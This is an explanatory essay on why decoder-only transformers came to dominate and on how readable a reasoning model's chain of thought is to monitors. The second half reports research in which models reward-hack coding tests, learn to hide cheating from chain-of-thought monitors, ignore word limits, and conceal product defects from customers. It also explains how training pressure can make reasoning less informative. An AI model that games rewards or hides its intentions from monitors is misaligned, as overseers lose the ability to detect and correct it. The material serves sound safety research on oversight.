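Reinforcement learning works on encoder–decoders, at least for short outputs, yet since 2022 hardly anyone has built a large general-purpose assistant on one. Post-training may have entrenched decoder-only models if RLHF and then verifiable-reward training needed fast sampling and efficient log-probability computation, developers wrote their tools for decoder-only models, and every other architecture became too expensive to try. Alternatively, decoder-only models may already have been the dominant choice for pretraining, and developers built post-training around the models they had.

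Post-training could have played a large part in keeping decoder-only models in use even if it had no part in their initial spread.

### Large models and RLHF before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The table lists some of the best-known earlier language models alongside the main work on RLHF.

| Period | Language models (parameters) | RLHF work |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | T5: encoder–decoder (11 billion) | OpenAI trains GPT-2 on human preferences |
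| 2020 | GPT-3: decoder-only (175 billion) | OpenAI trains GPT-style models to summarise |
| 2021 | Gopher: decoder-only (280 billion) | OpenAI's WebGPT, built on GPT-3 |
| January to April 2022 | PaLM: decoder-only (540 billion) | InstructGPT, built on GPT-3; Anthropic's decoder-only assistant |
| May to October 2022 | UL2: encoder–decoder (20 billion); Flan-T5: encoder–decoder (11 billion) | DeepMind's Sparrow, built on the decoder-only Chinchilla |

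Gopher and PaLM are the most useful cases because they didn't come from OpenAI. DeepMind published Gopher about three months before the InstructGPT paper. Google published PaLM a month after it, but a model with 540 billion parameters takes longer than a month to plan and train. OpenAI's earlier public experiments could have influenced both labs, but better summaries of Reddit posts would have been a weak reason to choose an architecture for a model that size.

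Every entry in the RLHF column is decoder-only, but this doesn't show that anyone tried both layouts and found decoder-only a better fit. OpenAI did most of the early work and used its own GPT models. Anthropic and DeepMind also trained models they already had.

Among smaller models, though, decoder-only designs had not clearly won before ChatGPT. Google released the encoder-decoder models UL2 and Flan-T5 in roughly the six months before it. Yi Tay, who worked on UL2 at Google, notes in *What happened to BERT & T5?* (2024) that the largest Flan-T5 scored over 55% on MMLU, which was good for its size. The largest decoder-only models were far bigger, and PaLM had 27 times as many parameters as UL2.

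In March 2023, Su Jianlin wrote in *Why are current LLMs all using a Decoder-only architecture?* that most research on models above 10 billion parameters focused on decoder-only designs, and that even Google, which had not committed entirely to them, had put a lot of effort into PaLM. ChatGPT had been released less than four months earlier, so most of the models he had in mind must date from before it.

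### Supervised fine-tuning favoured the other layout

In the best comparison from 2022, decoder-only models did not gain the most from supervised post-training. They should have if they became entrenched because their architecture suited post-training.

Wang, Roberts and colleagues tested models on tasks without worked examples in the prompt. A decoder-only model trained to predict the next token performed best straight after pretraining. But an encoder–decoder pretrained to restore masked text performed best after multitask fine-tuning, which is supervised training on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions.

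Zhang and colleagues note that the encoder–decoders in the RedLLM study had twice as many parameters as the decoder-only models for comparable computation, as in the Gemma 2 comparison. Even so, someone in 2022 who planned to fine-tune a model and cared mainly about accuracy for a given amount of computation had a good reason to choose an encoder–decoder.

"What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?" (2022) found that decoder-only models did best straight after pretraining, but that encoder-decoder models pretrained with masked language modeling did best after multitask fine-tuning. Few developers switched to encoder-decoder models. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the paper, released BLOOM, a decoder-only model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022. Developers seem to have given more weight to results straight after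 pretraining, which makes sense if a model has to serve many users who will never fine-tune it.

Hyung Won Chung, who worked on Flan-T5 at Google before joining OpenAI, has suggested why fine-tuning helped encoder–decoders so much. In a 2024 guest lecture for *Stanford CS25*, he recalled that his team spent almost all its time fine-tuning PaLM and about three days on T5, yet T5 improved a lot more. He suspects the difference came from the length of the texts. The 1,832 academic tasks they used had long inputs, which made them difficult, and short answers, because nobody had a good way to grade long ones. An encoder–decoder has separate weights for input and output, which suits data in which the two look very different.

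Chat assistants write long answers, and each answer becomes part of the model's input in the next turn. Chung therefore sees little reason now to use separate weights for input and output. He presents this as a hypothesis and ran no experiment that varied answer length.

Chung doesn't connect his point to reinforcement learning, but RLHF may have hurt encoder–decoders indirectly, by letting developers train on long outputs, where the encoder contributes least. A reward model trained on human comparisons can grade a long answer that has no single correct version. This can only be part of the explanation, because InstructGPT's contractors also wrote full-length demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and users would have wanted long answers from a chatbot however its developers trained it.

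### Training libraries and sampling engines

Policy-gradient code can train both decoder-only and encoder–decoder models. RL4LMs ran the same PPO code on both in 2022, and TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, has offered a class that adds a value head to an encoder–decoder. Sampling is harder, and later libraries such as OpenRLHF and verl usually leave it to a separate inference engine, often vLLM.

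In June 2023, the user shermansiu (2023) noted in *Adding support for encoder-decoder models, like T5 or BART* that vLLM supported only decoder-only models and asked whether this would change. A maintainer replied the same day that support was planned but needed a notable change to the code that manages stored attention results. For a decoder-only model, vLLM keeps one growing set of results per answer. An encoder–decoder also needs stored results for cross-attention, which depend on the length of the input and stay fixed while the model generates its answer. In November the maintainer said the team wasn't actively working on this, encouraged volunteers to do it, and warned that other parts of the code probably assumed a decoder-only model too.

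vLLM gained its first working encoder–decoder, BART, in August 2024, about 14 months after the request. Many features were still missing. The developer who completed the work, afeldman-nm (2024), in *Encoder/decoder models & feature compatibility*, listed speculative decoding and automatic prefix caching (reusing stored results when requests begin with the same text) as difficult and low-priority. These are features that make rollouts cheaper, at least for decoder-only models.

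T5 still didn't work, for a reason that has little to do with encoders. Attention adds a matrix A to the scores S before the softmax:

$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}(S + A)$$

For a causal mask, A contains only zeros and minus infinities, which vLLM's fast routines could handle. T5 also uses A to encode how far apart two tokens are, which requires different numbers for different distances. At the time, no attention routine in vLLM could use an arbitrary A throughout generation. vLLM therefore couldn't support T5, the most popular family of encoder–decoders, because of how its designers chose to represent position in 2019. A newer encoder–decoder with a different position scheme would not have had this problem.

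The vLLM project announced V1, a rebuilt version of its engine, in January 2025. V1's scheduler treats prompt tokens and output tokens alike. It tracks how many tokens each request has left to process, and it can split a long prompt into chunks. This design suits a single causal stack better than an encoder-decoder model, because a bidirectional encoder needs the whole input before it can finish even the first token's vector, and its tokens go through different weights from the decoder's.

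An early version of vLLM's *v1 guide* listed encoder–decoder support as planned, and a later version listed it as delayed. In September 2025, Bryant (2025) added support for Whisper, an encoder–decoder that transcribes speech, in *v1* and disabled the tests for BART. Soon afterwards, vLLM's developers removed the old engine, including its encoder–decoder code. By September 2026, vLLM supported Whisper directly and offered BART and the image model Florence-2 through a plugin. The guide marks all other encoder–decoders as removed, which means the developers would bring them back only if there were strong demand.

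Mamba models replace some or all of the attention layers with a different mechanism, so they aren't easy to support either. The same early guide listed them as planned, next to encoder–decoders, and they now work fully except for prefix caching. They fit the scheduler because they process prompt and output as one sequence. But the difference probably also reflects demand, since companies were releasing new language models with Mamba layers and almost no new encoder–decoders. Whisper, an encoder–decoder, gained support because people used it for speech recognition.

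In these discussions, the developers attribute the omission of encoder–decoders to complexity, missing features and user demand, not to reinforcement learning. The first request also came nearly two years before vLLM 0.8.0, which added a document on RLHF in early 2025. The engine therefore favoured decoder-only models because people wanted to run them, and that preference carried over to its use in reinforcement learning. This history covers only one engine, whose limits wouldn't have held back a company with its own software, such as Google.

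### The cost of changing layout

Missing engine support matters more for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on existing answers needs no sampling and can be done with ordinary training software. Suppose rollouts take 70% of the time in a reinforcement learning run, and a model without a fast engine samples five times more slowly. The run then takes 0.3 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 times as long. The fivefold figure is only illustrative, but any slowdown in sampling lengthens a reinforcement learning run in this way. This is the clearest way post-training could keep developers using decoder-only models, even though it wasn't why they first adopted them.

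A team that wants to fine-tune an encoder–decoder also needs a pretrained one to start from, and recent ones are scarce and small. Zhang and colleagues trained the RedLLM models and their decoder-only counterparts from scratch, using up to 256 of Google's TPU v5p chips for up to a month per model, and the largest had only 8 billion parameters. A team that starts from an existing decoder-only model, such as Llama or Qwen, can skip this pretraining.

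Converting an existing decoder-only model takes much less training than starting from scratch. In the Gemma 2 study, Zhang and colleagues reused decoder-only models partly because good ones of many sizes were already available. The converted models matched the originals after training on tens of billions of tokens, roughly 1% or less of the 8 trillion used to pretrain Gemma 2.

Encoder–decoders can reuse some of the materials made for decoder-only models. Gemma 2's pretraining data included a larger teacher model's predictions for each next token. The researchers could keep these predictions when the encoder received the first half of a text and the decoder continued it. They had to drop them for the UL2 objective, in which the model restores missing pieces of text, because matching them to the new targets was too complicated. An encoder–decoder that writes ordinary text from left to right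 can reuse a good deal of decoder-only work, and more of it than one trained the way T5 was.

Reward models carry over fairly well to a new policy model because they need only the finished text, though their scores may be less reliable if the new model writes in a style unlike their training data. Value models and reference models are harder to reuse because they work token by token and must divide text into the same tokens as the policy, as models from the same family usually do.

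Gemma 2's RLHF recipe also worked on a model that wasn't decoder-only, with only the learning rate changed. This suggests that RLHF recipes aren't closely tied to the decoder-only layout.

A company with its own models and software could practically switch away from decoder-only models if doing so brought some benefit. University groups that depend on open models and vLLM face more serious obstacles, and these groups do a lot of the published work on new training methods.

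Zhang, Suganthan and Hora wrote in *T5Gemma* (July 2025) that encoder–decoders were still popular for many practical uses, such as summarisation and translation. In its announcement of *T5Gemma 2*, Google recommends the models for experiments and for running on users' own devices. They are too small to compete with the biggest assistants.

### What practitioners give as reasons

People who worked on these models have explained the shift to decoder-only designs in some detail, but they hardly mention reinforcement learning.

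| Source | Main reasons | Place of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Su | Efficient training, simpler engineering, properties of causal attention | None |
| Chung | Cheaper computation favours simpler designs; longer outputs; reuse of stored results in chat | Instruction fine-tuning; RLHF only in the host's introduction |
| Tay | One model for all tasks; more of each text contributes to learning | Supervised fine-tuning and alignment in general |
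| Zhang and colleagues (RedLLM) | Success of the GPT models | Not among the reasons for the shift |

Chung makes the broadest argument, that researchers should keep removing built-in assumptions because these help when computation is scarce but get in the way later. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows about tenfold every five years. He counts the encoder–decoder's separate weights and bidirectional attention among the assumptions to remove. An encoder–decoder becomes practically the same as a decoder-only model if it shares weights between the two stacks, lets each decoder layer attend to the matching encoder layer and applies a causal mask to the input.

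This theory is about which designs do best as budgets grow, not how developers fine-tune them. Chung himself calls the talk strongly opinionated. His evidence on bidirectional attention is anecdotal. His team fine-tuned models with and without it and saw only a small difference. The Gemma 2 study later found a much clearer benefit, so the question is still open, at least for smaller models.

T5, an encoder–decoder, was trained to restore short missing pieces of text, so only a small share of the tokens in each text produced a training signal, whereas next-token prediction uses nearly all of them. If an objective hides 15% of the tokens, a model needs between six and seven times as much text to make the same number of predictions. Tay considers this a serious handicap when the objective is used alone, but points out that encoder–decoders and decoder-only models can use either objective. Encoder–decoders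 may therefore have become less popular partly because people associated them with T5's training objective.

He also explains that encoder-only models such as BERT fell out of use because they needed a separate output layer for each task, whereas researchers wanted one model for everything. Encoder–decoders could do that just as well as decoder-only models, so this doesn't explain why decoder-only models won.

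Su offers a more mathematical reason, suspecting that causal attention is more expressive because its matrix has full rank. For n tokens, attention computes an n-by-n matrix of scores from vectors of length d, which is often much smaller than n (64 against 512 in one version of BERT). The score matrix therefore has a rank of at most d, meaning that all its rows are combinations of d basic patterns. A causal mask makes the final matrix triangular with only positive numbers on its diagonal, so its determinant is positive and its rank is full.

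The conclusion doesn't really follow, because a matrix can have full rank without representing anything more useful, and Su acknowledges that the softmax also raises the rank of a bidirectional matrix to some extent. He also trained two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch, which differed only in whether the input had a causal mask, and found no benefit from bidirectional attention. The T5 researchers had found a large benefit in a similar comparison. In a follow-up, *FAQ for "Why are modern LLMs all Decoder-only architectures?"*, Su (2023) doubts that they controlled all the variables, but also notes that they fine-tuned their models after pretraining and he didn't. Fine-tuning could well explain the disagreement, since both later studies by Zhang and colleagues found bidirectional attention helpful after it.

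Zhang and colleagues mostly credit the success of the GPT models for the shift to decoder-only models, and don't think encoder–decoders were incapable. They cite two papers for that success, which introduced GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither model was trained with reinforcement learning. Most readers would take "success of the GPT models" to include ChatGPT, but the citations suggest they mean the earlier models.

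Chung's silence is the most telling, because his host introduced him as having worked on RLHF and reasoning at OpenAI, so he would have known if reinforcement learning had been a major reason. But he may not have been free to discuss it, and his lecture was about the history of transformer design. The three accounts from 2023 and 2024 also predate DeepSeek-R1, so we can't use them to judge whether training with verifiable rewards has since made other layouts less attractive.

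### Adoption and persistence

Post-training probably had little to do with the adoption of decoder-only models. GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM were all decoder-only before RLHF had produced a widely used assistant, and the supervised post-training of the time favoured encoder–decoders. Even the early open chatbots that followed ChatGPT needed no reinforcement learning of their own. Stanford's Alpaca and Vicuna, both released in March 2023, were made by supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA, a decoder-only model that Meta had just made available to researchers. Their developers chose LLaMA because it performed well and they had access to it.

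ChatGPT made a decoder-only model famous, and RLHF was part of what made it pleasant to use. Companies that set out to copy ChatGPT would naturally copy its architecture too. In that sense post-training helped decoder-only models after 2022, but it would have done the same for encoder–decoder models if OpenAI had built ChatGPT as one.

It is harder to assess whether post-training kept decoder-only models dominant, because their advantages in pretraining could also explain it. In the RedLLM study, decoder-only models gave the best predictions for almost any training budget, except at the low end. The encoder–decoders were also less stable in training and needed an extra normalisation step. Their disadvantage was modest and shrank as budgets grew, but a developer about to spend millions of dollars on pretraining has little reason to accept even a small one. Decoder-only models could therefore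 have stayed dominant even without reinforcement learning.

Post-training has most likely made it harder for developers to move away from decoder-only models. It made fast sampling part of training at a time when the open engines served those models best, and it shifted attention to long outputs, where an encoder contributes least. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Doing so would require training an encoder–decoder and a decoder-only model with the same data and computing budget, equally good sampling software, and the same reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Tools and habit would explain the encoder–decoder's absence if it did as well, but if it fell behind, developers would have had a technical reason to stay with decoder-only models.

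## What sampled chains of thought let an inspector see

Because an autoregressive model reasons in words, a developer or a second model can check its chain of thought for signs of trouble before it answers or runs a command. OpenAI tried this during a training run on what was then its most advanced model. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, an older model, was very effective at spotting reward hacking in coding tasks. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the developers did not intend, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs.

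Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Because a verifiable reward does not score the reasoning, monitorability depends on how training happened to shape that text.

### Cutting, editing and resampling

An inspector with access to the model can also cut a chain of thought short, change a line, or let the model continue from halfway, and see how the answer changes. Computing the exact probability of a given answer after a given chain takes one forward pass. Suppose a model gives the answer 17 a probability of 0.90 after its own chain of thought. If the probability is still 0.88 without the chain, the text made little difference, but if it falls to 0.05, the answer depended on the text.

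Lanham and colleagues ran an early set of such tests in 2023. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how they shortened chains of thought, inserted mistakes, reworded the text or replaced it with filler tokens, and measured the effect on the final answer. An inserted mistake tests whether the answer follows the text, while filler tests whether the extra positions help by themselves, as with the row of dots mentioned earlier.

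An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though, because a model that reaches the right result despite an inserted mistake may have corrected the mistake or may not have used its written reasoning. Resampling avoids this problem because the model continues only from text it wrote itself.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a resampling test that Du and colleagues developed. The test samples several continuations from each of a series of increasingly long prefixes of a chain of thought, and estimates how likely the model is to reach its original answer from each prefix. A span of text counts as consequential if adding it changes that probability by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence.

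By this measure, many chains of thought contain no consequential span. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 41.9% of the chains from gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) had at least one. On a set of ethical judgements with two possible answers, the figure for the smaller gpt-oss-20b was 15%, and 24% when the prompt contained a cue favouring one answer.

The other chains may still have been useful. If the probability of the final answer climbs from 0.3 to 0.9 in ten steps of 0.06, no step passes the threshold, although the chain as a whole changed the outcome. Some real effects will also miss the 95% requirement because the software can sample only a limited number of continuations. But on easy questions the answer may well have been fixed before the model wrote anything, and then a reader can't learn much from the text about where the answer came from.

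### Text that the answer needs and text that explains it

These experiments show whether an answer depends on the text, but the text can still leave out the real reason. Suppose a model compares two job applicants by giving them points for experience and skills, then picks the one with the higher total. If an inspector changes the points, the choice changes, so the choice depends on the text. But if the model gave one applicant fewer points because of their name and never mentioned it, the text omits what mattered most. Conversely, a model can settle on an answer immediately and then give a truthful account of why, which an inspector could delete without changing the answer.

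Fu and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can be monitorable, meaning that it provides useful evidence about behaviour, without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. A monitor checking whether a program cheats on its tests can do well with a partial account, as long as that account includes the cheating.

Needing the text does help the monitor. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that models have more trouble evading monitors when a task requires them to compute in the chain of thought. But an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), proves that dependence is not enough. Write x for the prompt, z for the chain of thought, o for the output and y for the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats. If y depends only on the prompt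 and the output, then

$$I(z; o \mid x) = I(z; y \mid x) + I(z; o \mid x, y)$$

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output or the property once the prompt is known.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs. Two are honest and two cheat, and each pair has one version with a loop and one with recursion. If the chain of thought only chooses between a loop and recursion, it rules out half of the programs, so it carries one bit of information about the output. That bit belongs entirely to the last term. It gives no information about cheating, so a monitor that reads the chain still has to guess whether the program cheats.

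The same paper shows that reading the chain can raise a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most the square root of 2I(z; y | x), where the mutual information I is measured in nats. If the chain carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less because it misinterprets the text or misjudges the behaviour that the text describes. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudging the behaviour to be the larger source of error with current models.

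### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought is truthful, researchers usually ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when given the hint but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. Fu and colleagues report that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found such omissions, the latter in reasoning models.

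Newer work has found a problem with scoring these tests. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. At least 40 of the 60 hinted answers are due to the hint, but nobody knows which ones. Suppose exactly 40 are, and a monitor reports the hint's influence in 30 of the 60. If all 30 reports concern answers due to the hint, the monitor caught 30 of the 40, or 75%. If 20 of the reports concern answers the model would have given anyway, it caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%.

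Fu and colleagues derive both limits. Let R be the smallest possible share of hinted answers that the hint caused (2/3 in the example) and T the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags (1/2). The true detection rate r then satisfies

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{T + R - 1}{R}\right\} \le r \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{T}{R}\right\}$$

A widely used measure of monitorability gives only the upper limit, which can change a conclusion. After one kind of training, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters improved by 12.45 points when the score was based on the upper limit but worsened by 6.22 points when it was based on the lower limit. The two limits coincide if the model never gives the target answer without the hint, so experimenters can avoid much of this discrepancy by hinting at answers the model would otherwise never choose.

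Yan and Hewitt (2026) note in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that hints also make the monitor's job easier in one respect. The hint is in the prompt, so a monitor only has to look for a mention of it in the reasoning. When a model has learned a habit in training, the prompt contains no such clue.

### Rewarding the reasoning itself

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives two reasons why ordinary reinforcement learning should leave a model's chain of thought informative. The model isn't penalised for anything it writes there, and training favours chains of thought that help it reach a good answer. The first reason no longer holds if the reward also depends on the chain of thought.

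Suppose developers give a coding model 1 point for passing the tests and subtract 1 point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The model samples four answers. The first is an honest attempt that fails and gets 0, and the second is an honest attempt that passes and gets 1. The third passes by cheating, but its chain of thought states the plan, so it gets 1 − 1 = 0. The fourth also passes by cheating, but its chain of thought doesn't mention this, so it gets 1. The mean reward is 0.5, so the honest solution and the silent cheat both have an advantage of +0.5. On hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, training mostly reinforces silent cheating.

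Experiments show that training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. After Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way, 86.3% of its programs were hacks, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of those. For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought directly.

The KL penalty also puts pressure on the reasoning, though less obviously, because it usually applies to the chain of thought as well as the answer. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to hack a coding environment although the prompt asked them not to. The reasoning matched the hacking in the model trained without a KL penalty, but not in the model trained with one. One plausible explanation is that the penalty discourages unusual reasoning, such as an open plan to cheat, while the reward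 for cheating outweighs the penalty on the answer. Two runs are too few to establish this, but if the effect is real, developers of reasoning models who dropped the penalty for other reasons may also have made the reasoning easier to monitor.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

A policy against grading the chain of thought can fail if the training software doesn't enforce it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the mistake with a new automated detection system, which is also its main remedy.

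Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* puts the affected share at 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of Anthropic's models, including Mythos, compared with 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

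OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the mistake and got the same monitorability score.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only in those cases. Since 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, that would be about 15 in a million. An average score would barely move, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals.

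It is hard to say how much training this would take, because frontier training runs are so large. The reviewer assumes a run of ten trillion tokens and estimates that the equivalent of up to 1.5 billion tokens of direct pressure on the reasoning could have escaped OpenAI's checks. In OpenAI's experiments, training on more samples than this accident affected did not change certain properties of the reasoning. But those properties, such as how confident the text sounds, may respond differently from a rare admission of bad intentions.

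The effects may also carry over to later models, because developers sometimes fine-tune new models on text from older ones. A new model could then inherit reasoning habits that its own training did not reward.

### Pressure that spreads from answers to reasoning

Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't fully protect it. Suppose a grader sees only final answers and penalises any answer that admits to taking a shortcut. With z for the chain of thought and a for the answer, the policy gradient is

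$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(a)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z) \big) \Big]$$

The reward for the answer multiplies both terms. If chains of thought that discuss a shortcut tend to lead to answers that admit it, the first term makes those chains less likely, even though no grader reads them.

Developers could remove the first term from this penalty with a loss mask, so that only the answer's tokens count. But the penalty can still change the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both parts. Suppose the word "shortcut" has a probability of 0.2 at some point in the chain, and the update on answers lowers the network's raw score for that word by 1 everywhere. Its probability in the chain then falls to about 0.08. A large network can learn to treat the two contexts differently, but a penalty on answers does not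 reward this.

Drori and colleagues reported this kind of spread in their 2025 paper *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*. Yan and Hewitt cite it for the risk that arises simply because one model writes both the reasoning and the graded output. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues, who found that obfuscation learned this way can carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained on. Redwood's reviewer thinks this spillover could plausibly matter more for OpenAI's models than the small amount of accidental grading.

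An encoder–decoder would have the same problem as a decoder-only model, because its decoder writes both the chain of thought and the answer. Developers would need two models to avoid sharing weights, one to write the reasoning and another to read it and write the answer. Even then, the first term in the gradient would remain unless they removed it too.

| | Penalty on answers also updates the chain's tokens | Penalty updates only the answer's tokens |
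|---|---|---|
| One model writes both | Pressure through selection of chains and through shared weights | Pressure through shared weights |
| Separate models | Pressure through selection of chains | No direct route to the reasoning |

The reasoning model would still need some reward, for example from a program that checks whether the answer is correct, and the setup should work as long as that reward doesn't itself favour concealment. The separate answer model adds only modest computation, because it can process a 20,000-token chain of thought in one parallel pass, though its weights take up memory. A bigger worry is that a capable answer model could learn to ignore the reasoning and work out its own answer. A monitor would then read honest text that had little to do with what the system did, so developers would still need to test whether changes to the chain affect the answer.

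### Rewards that contradict the instructions

Yan and Hewitt studied a problem that can arise even if nobody penalises the reasoning or any admission in the answer. Real tasks rarely have perfect checks, so a model may earn rewards for something other than what the prompt asks. They trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using a method similar to GRPO. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with a correct reward and another with a flawed one, using the same prompts. A separate model then read each prompt and chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing a goal other than the one in the prompt.

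The table shows results averaged over the three models. The monitoring score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the monitor flags hacks with how often it doesn't flag other answers. The last column shows the score after a remedy described below.

| Task | What the flawed reward favours | Hack rate | Monitoring score | Score after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
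| Judge two answers that people like equally | The answer from Google's Gemini | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but failing others | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the first task, some answers were three times the permitted length, although the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. A much stronger monitor helped little, and on the judging task it didn't help at all, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

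This can happen because once nearly all the answers in a group exceed the limit, they get the same reward whatever their reasoning discusses, so the policy gradient does not push the reasoning to change. The model can learn to write long answers without ever planning to. These tasks are hard for the monitor because the hacks need very little thought. A monitor that could see the output would catch every violation of the word limit by counting words.

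Another experiment shows that a chain of thought can help a model produce its output without helping a reader understand it. Yan and Hewitt gave chains of thought from the trained models to an untrained model, which then wrote the answers. On the word-limit task, chains that merely listed many topics to cover led to about as many violations as chains that openly stated the flawed reward, though only the latter showed a reader why the violations occurred.

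As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt train each model twice. After the first run, a language model uses sample answers and their rewards to generate descriptions of what the reward favours. The software keeps the description that most improves an untrained model's reward. In the second run, half the samples for each prompt are generated with this description added, but the update trains the model to write the same text without it. The model learns to write the real goal in its reasoning. The monitor then detected 85% of the hacks instead of 18%.

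The remedy requires two complete training runs, and it led to false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task. The models still hacked in 79% of cases, down from 87%. A developer with an accurate description of a flawed reward would do better to fix the reward, so the description may be more useful than the second training run.

### Training for monitorability

Some researchers now train models directly to make their reasoning more informative. Fu and colleagues tried three methods, using pairs of prompts with and without an added influence such as a hint. In two of them, the model learns to describe the influence from a copy of itself that is given extra guidance. In the third, a judge rewards such descriptions. All three generally improved the monitoring scores. But each needs examples of the influences developers want to detect, and the most worrying behaviour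 may be one nobody anticipated.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* avoids labels by rewarding chains of thought that help to predict the output. For each prompt, the model samples n chains z with their outputs o. The reward for pair i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\, \log \frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where p with the subscripts i and k is the probability of output i after chain k, and |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose an output of three tokens has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three other chains. The average is 0.3, the logarithm of 0.8/0.3 is 0.98, and dividing by three gives a reward of 0.33. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero.

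This objective suits autoregressive models. With 16 samples per prompt, the software has to score 256 combinations of chain and output. But it needs no new samples, each score is exact, and it can reuse the stored results for each chain across all 16 outputs. A masked diffusion model would usually have to subtract one approximate log-probability from another, and the errors might not cancel.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from giving ordinary words private meanings.

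Further training can partly restore the informativeness of chains of thought that earlier training had reduced. In one test, gpt-oss-120b had learned to write shorter chains of thought. A judge rated how complete and readable they were on a four-point scale, and the average on GPQA Diamond had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss, a gain of less than 0.2 points, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

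The other repairs were larger. One of the models was the Qwen2.5 model trained against a monitor, and the other was a customer-support model that had learned from documents about monitoring to conceal product defects and its reasons for doing so.

| Model | Rate of bad behaviour before | After | Share the monitor caught before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
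| Customer-support model | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected hacks fell from about 85% to 17% of the coding model's programs. For customer support, undetected denials of a defect fell from about 34% to under 2% of the relevant conversations.

The models behaved more honestly after the new training, although its objective doesn't reward honesty. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues swapped chains of thought between the versions of the coding model from before and after the training. The old version tended to write correct programs when given the new version's chains. Most of the improvement therefore came from different reasoning, and only some from describing the same bad behaviour more openly.

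It also improved monitoring of models without such a history. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor used partial reasoning to predict whether a model's response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. There is weaker evidence that answers came to depend more on the text. After training, the share of chains with a consequential span rose from 37.4% to 41.9% for the shortened gpt-oss-120b, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. On the ethical judgements, the chains became about twice as long, and consequential spans made up a smaller part of them.

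Training for monitorability also optimises the reasoning, so it could in principle cause the damage that OpenAI's policy aims to prevent. The reward is highest when the chain of thought determines the output, and the model could achieve that by copying out the answer in advance. The reward is also calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model understands could earn as much as plain English. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which used the same kind of reward, acknowledges the first risk but reports no copying in its experiments.

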